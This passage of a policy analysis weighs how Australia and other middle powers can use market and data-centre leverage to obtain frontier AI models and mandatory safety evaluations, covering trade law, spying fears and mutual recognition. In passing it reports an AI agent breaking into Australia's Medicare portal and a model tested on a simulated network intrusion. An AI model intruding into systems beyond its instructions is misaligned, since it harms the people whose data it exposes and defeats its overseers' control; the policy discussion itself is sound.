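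For a condition on market access, the relevant loss is what the developer would give up by no longer selling in the country. Suppose a developer makes US$300 million a year from Australian customers after running costs. If its chips would otherwise stand idle, leaving would cost it US$300 million a year. But if computing power is scarce and it could earn US$280 million by serving other customers with the same chips, leaving would cost only US$20 million, and an evaluation duty that cost US$40 million a year could drive it out. The developer would be more willing to stay if it feared losing customers to a rival for good, and more willing to leave if it feared that many other countries would copy the rule.

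A country that lost access to American models could run Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, and no foreign government could switch it off. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, while leading American models reached 28.5. The country's defenders would therefore have a weaker tool than attackers with an American model, and China could stop its companies from publishing later models. The smaller the gap between Chinese open-weight models and the leading American ones, the more a government can demand from American developers without fearing that they will leave.

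### Access, evaluation or both

Australia could use the same leverage for safety evaluation. Instead of asking for cheap computing power, it could ask a developer that wants a site to give the Australian AISI access to its models, including those it does not sell. This would give the developer a second reason to comply with the general evaluation duty in the planned Australian law.

The case for putting access first is that Australia would suffer quickly without it. Its banks and hospitals need strong models to defend themselves against attackers who have them. Other governments already test American models, but nobody else will negotiate access on Australia's behalf. The case for putting evaluation first is that a government that obtains a model without knowing its dangers may install it in the systems it is trying to protect. Data-centre approvals are also better suited to securing evaluation,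 because a developer can normally agree to a test but cannot guarantee that Washington will let it keep serving foreigners. However, the September request shows that Washington can interfere with tests too, at least before release.

A country can seek both access and evaluation if their combined cost stays below its leverage. In the example, the two demands together cost US$130 million and drive the developer to Japan. If Australia accepted most of another institute's results and ran only a few tests of its own, evaluation might cost US$5 million instead of US$40 million, which would lower the total to US$95 million and keep the developer in Australia. Access can also help evaluation, because an institute needs access to a model to test it. Merchant suggests that agreements with developers include a joint commitment to national-security tests.

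The two aims conflict when a test goes badly, because a minister who has spent a year negotiating for access to a model will not want to hear that it is unsafe. A narrow remit could make this worse. Joint tests of Chinese models would please Washington, but the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal came from an American developer. An institute that concentrated on what adversaries can do might never examine whether such an agent stays within its instructions.

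### Would developers leave?

Britain's Business Secretary has warned that the country could lose access to frontier models if it took a legal step. The events of 2026 weaken that objection. Britain had taken no such step and relied on developers' consent, yet its users lost access to Fable in June, and by September its institute was losing early access to new models. The US government caused both losses, and lighter British regulation would not have prevented them.

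Developers also have less reason to leave a country over evaluation than over many other rules. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in the United States two days before the June letter. Anthropic would find it hard to justify leaving another country over the same requirement. It might still object to a foreign tester, a demand for its model weights or a long delay, though a government could limit the delay by setting a deadline for the tests.

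Relocation is a more serious objection to a site condition, because the developer can still serve its Australian customers from Japan. A market condition would avoid this problem, but it would lack the extra leverage that the site provides.

### Retaliation and trade agreements

The US government could respond to an evaluation requirement with tariffs or limits on chips and models. Australia would bear these costs, not the developer, so they are not included in the leverage calculation. A requirement that costs a developer US$40 million could be a poor bargain if it provoked a tariff that cost Australian exporters US$1 billion.

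A government can make retaliation harder to justify by applying the same rule to Chinese, European and domestic developers, and by accepting American tests where they are good enough. The US government has also started to ask more of its own companies. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models. But the US government restricted its allies' access to models in June without publishing criteria, so it might retaliate even against a fair rule. Keeping technology agreements separate from trade talks, as Merchant advises, would help if the United States agreed to it.

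Trade law also imposes some limits. Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan, forbids a member to demand access to source code as a condition for the sale or use of mass-market software from another member. The United States is not a member, so an American company could not rely on the clause directly, but it might try to if a subsidiary in a member country owned the software. Australia's 2005 free trade agreement with the United States predates such clauses, but a new technology deal could introduce one.

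Most evaluations do not need source code. Evaluators can question the model, test a version without safeguards, or run their tests in an enclave that hides the weights. If a government did ask for the weights, it could argue that they are not source code, because they are numbers produced by training rather than instructions written by a programmer. That argument is reasonable but untested. Inspecting the software around the model, such as its filters and monitoring, would be more likely to break the ban on requiring source code.

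The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement protects algorithms expressed in source code, but it lets a regulator demand them for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" if the regulator keeps them confidential. A developer could argue that routine testing of every new model is not specific enough. Governments negotiating new agreements could prevent this dispute by naming model evaluation in the exception.

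### Duplicated tests, favouritism and spying

If twenty countries each evaluated the same model, they would waste the time of scarce evaluators, just as fifty US states would. The same model is usually sold everywhere, so most results should apply everywhere too. A country may need its own tests for local languages, laws or unusual infrastructure, but it has little reason to repeat a month of work on whether the model can help make a pathogen.

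Developers also fear that governments will use evaluation to help local companies. An official could delay a foreign model until a domestic rival was ready, or pass on what the evaluators had learned. Fixed deadlines and the same rules for foreign and domestic models would make such delays harder. To prevent leaks, the government could temporarily ban evaluators from working for competitors and give developers a right to compensation if information leaked.

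The fear of spying is reasonable, because an evaluator who receives a model early could use it to find flaws in other countries' systems. Merchant's proposal would increase that fear by drawing on the Australian Signals Directorate, whose A$9.9 billion expansion covers both offensive and defensive cyber work. The agency's skills are useful for testing, and its ties with American agencies may reassure the US government. But a developer may hesitate to give an unreleased model to people whose colleagues hack into computer systems. Australia could keep the testing staff separate from the agency's offensive teams and leave the weights on the developer's machines.

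### Joint action and mutual recognition

The last row of the table shows the effect of joint action. When Japan also requires evaluation, the developer no longer saves that cost by moving there, so Australia can ask for more without losing the project. If India joined too, the developer would have to look further for a country without the requirement. The three countries would not need to offer subsidies or make threats.

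There is little binding law to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed places that host no frontier developer but carry weight as markets or rule-makers, looking for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited conduct and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were binding. Outside the EU, none required a model developer to undergo or carry out evaluation. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the survey had the power to act on their results. The survey stops at 30 July, before Australia announced its plan, which is not yet law.

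In September 2026, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on AI oversight. Such statements are easier to agree on than laws, and the choice developers face will change only if several signatories impose the same duty.

It is also uncertain how far one country's rules improve safety in others. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that developers can comply market by market, selling the same model everywhere but providing full risk documents only where the law demands them. This differs from data protection, where companies often rebuilt their systems to European standards and then used them worldwide. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. An evaluation benefits users everywhere if the developer responds by retraining the model, but not if it only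 blocks a feature in Australia.

Mutual recognition would let governments accept each other's tests. AUKUS is a loose precedent, since the United States certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own and then dropped many licence requirements. A government relying on another's test would need the full report and a way to check that the model had not changed since. It could still decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable, because the same weakness may be more serious in one country than in another.

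The September request shows a danger of relying on a single institute. If Australia, Canada and Japan had all depended on UK AISI's tests, the request would have left them without an early evaluation. A group of countries would need at least two institutes able to do the most important tests, and a rule for what happens if a foreign government blocks one of those institutes. The countries could, for example, agree to postpone government purchases of a model until at least one member had examined it.

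Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees and pooled regional capability, and compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Pooling evaluators would cost far less than jointly funding a frontier model. But it would not give the group a replacement if the United States cut off access again, so it could complement a jointly funded model but not replace it.

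### Leicht's critique

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, doubts that these countries can constrain frontier developers at all. Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasons: the EU's AI Act has been repeatedly delayed and is politically difficult to enforce; international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI as a strategic necessity; and technology rules can no longer spread abroad while few politicians pay attention to them. Leicht concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how people and organisations use AI within their borders, and warns that trying to build their own frontier industry may leave them on a "permanent periphery".

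The 2026 restrictions support much of this. The US government overrode developers' arrangements with foreigners twice in four months, and in September a request was enough. But the situation in the EU has changed, as the Commission has used its powers over frontier developers since August and is reportedly preparing formal investigations of two of them. It has not yet fined anyone or taken a model off the market, so Leicht may still be right that enforcement will be fragile.

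Governing development and governing use are also less separate than the critique suggests. If Australia tells a hospital not to buy a model that no outsider has tested, it is regulating use, but the developer must let outsiders test the model to keep the customer. Several countries buying together could put considerable pressure on developers this way, without claiming authority over laboratories in California. But this pressure would not affect models that developers keep for their own staff.
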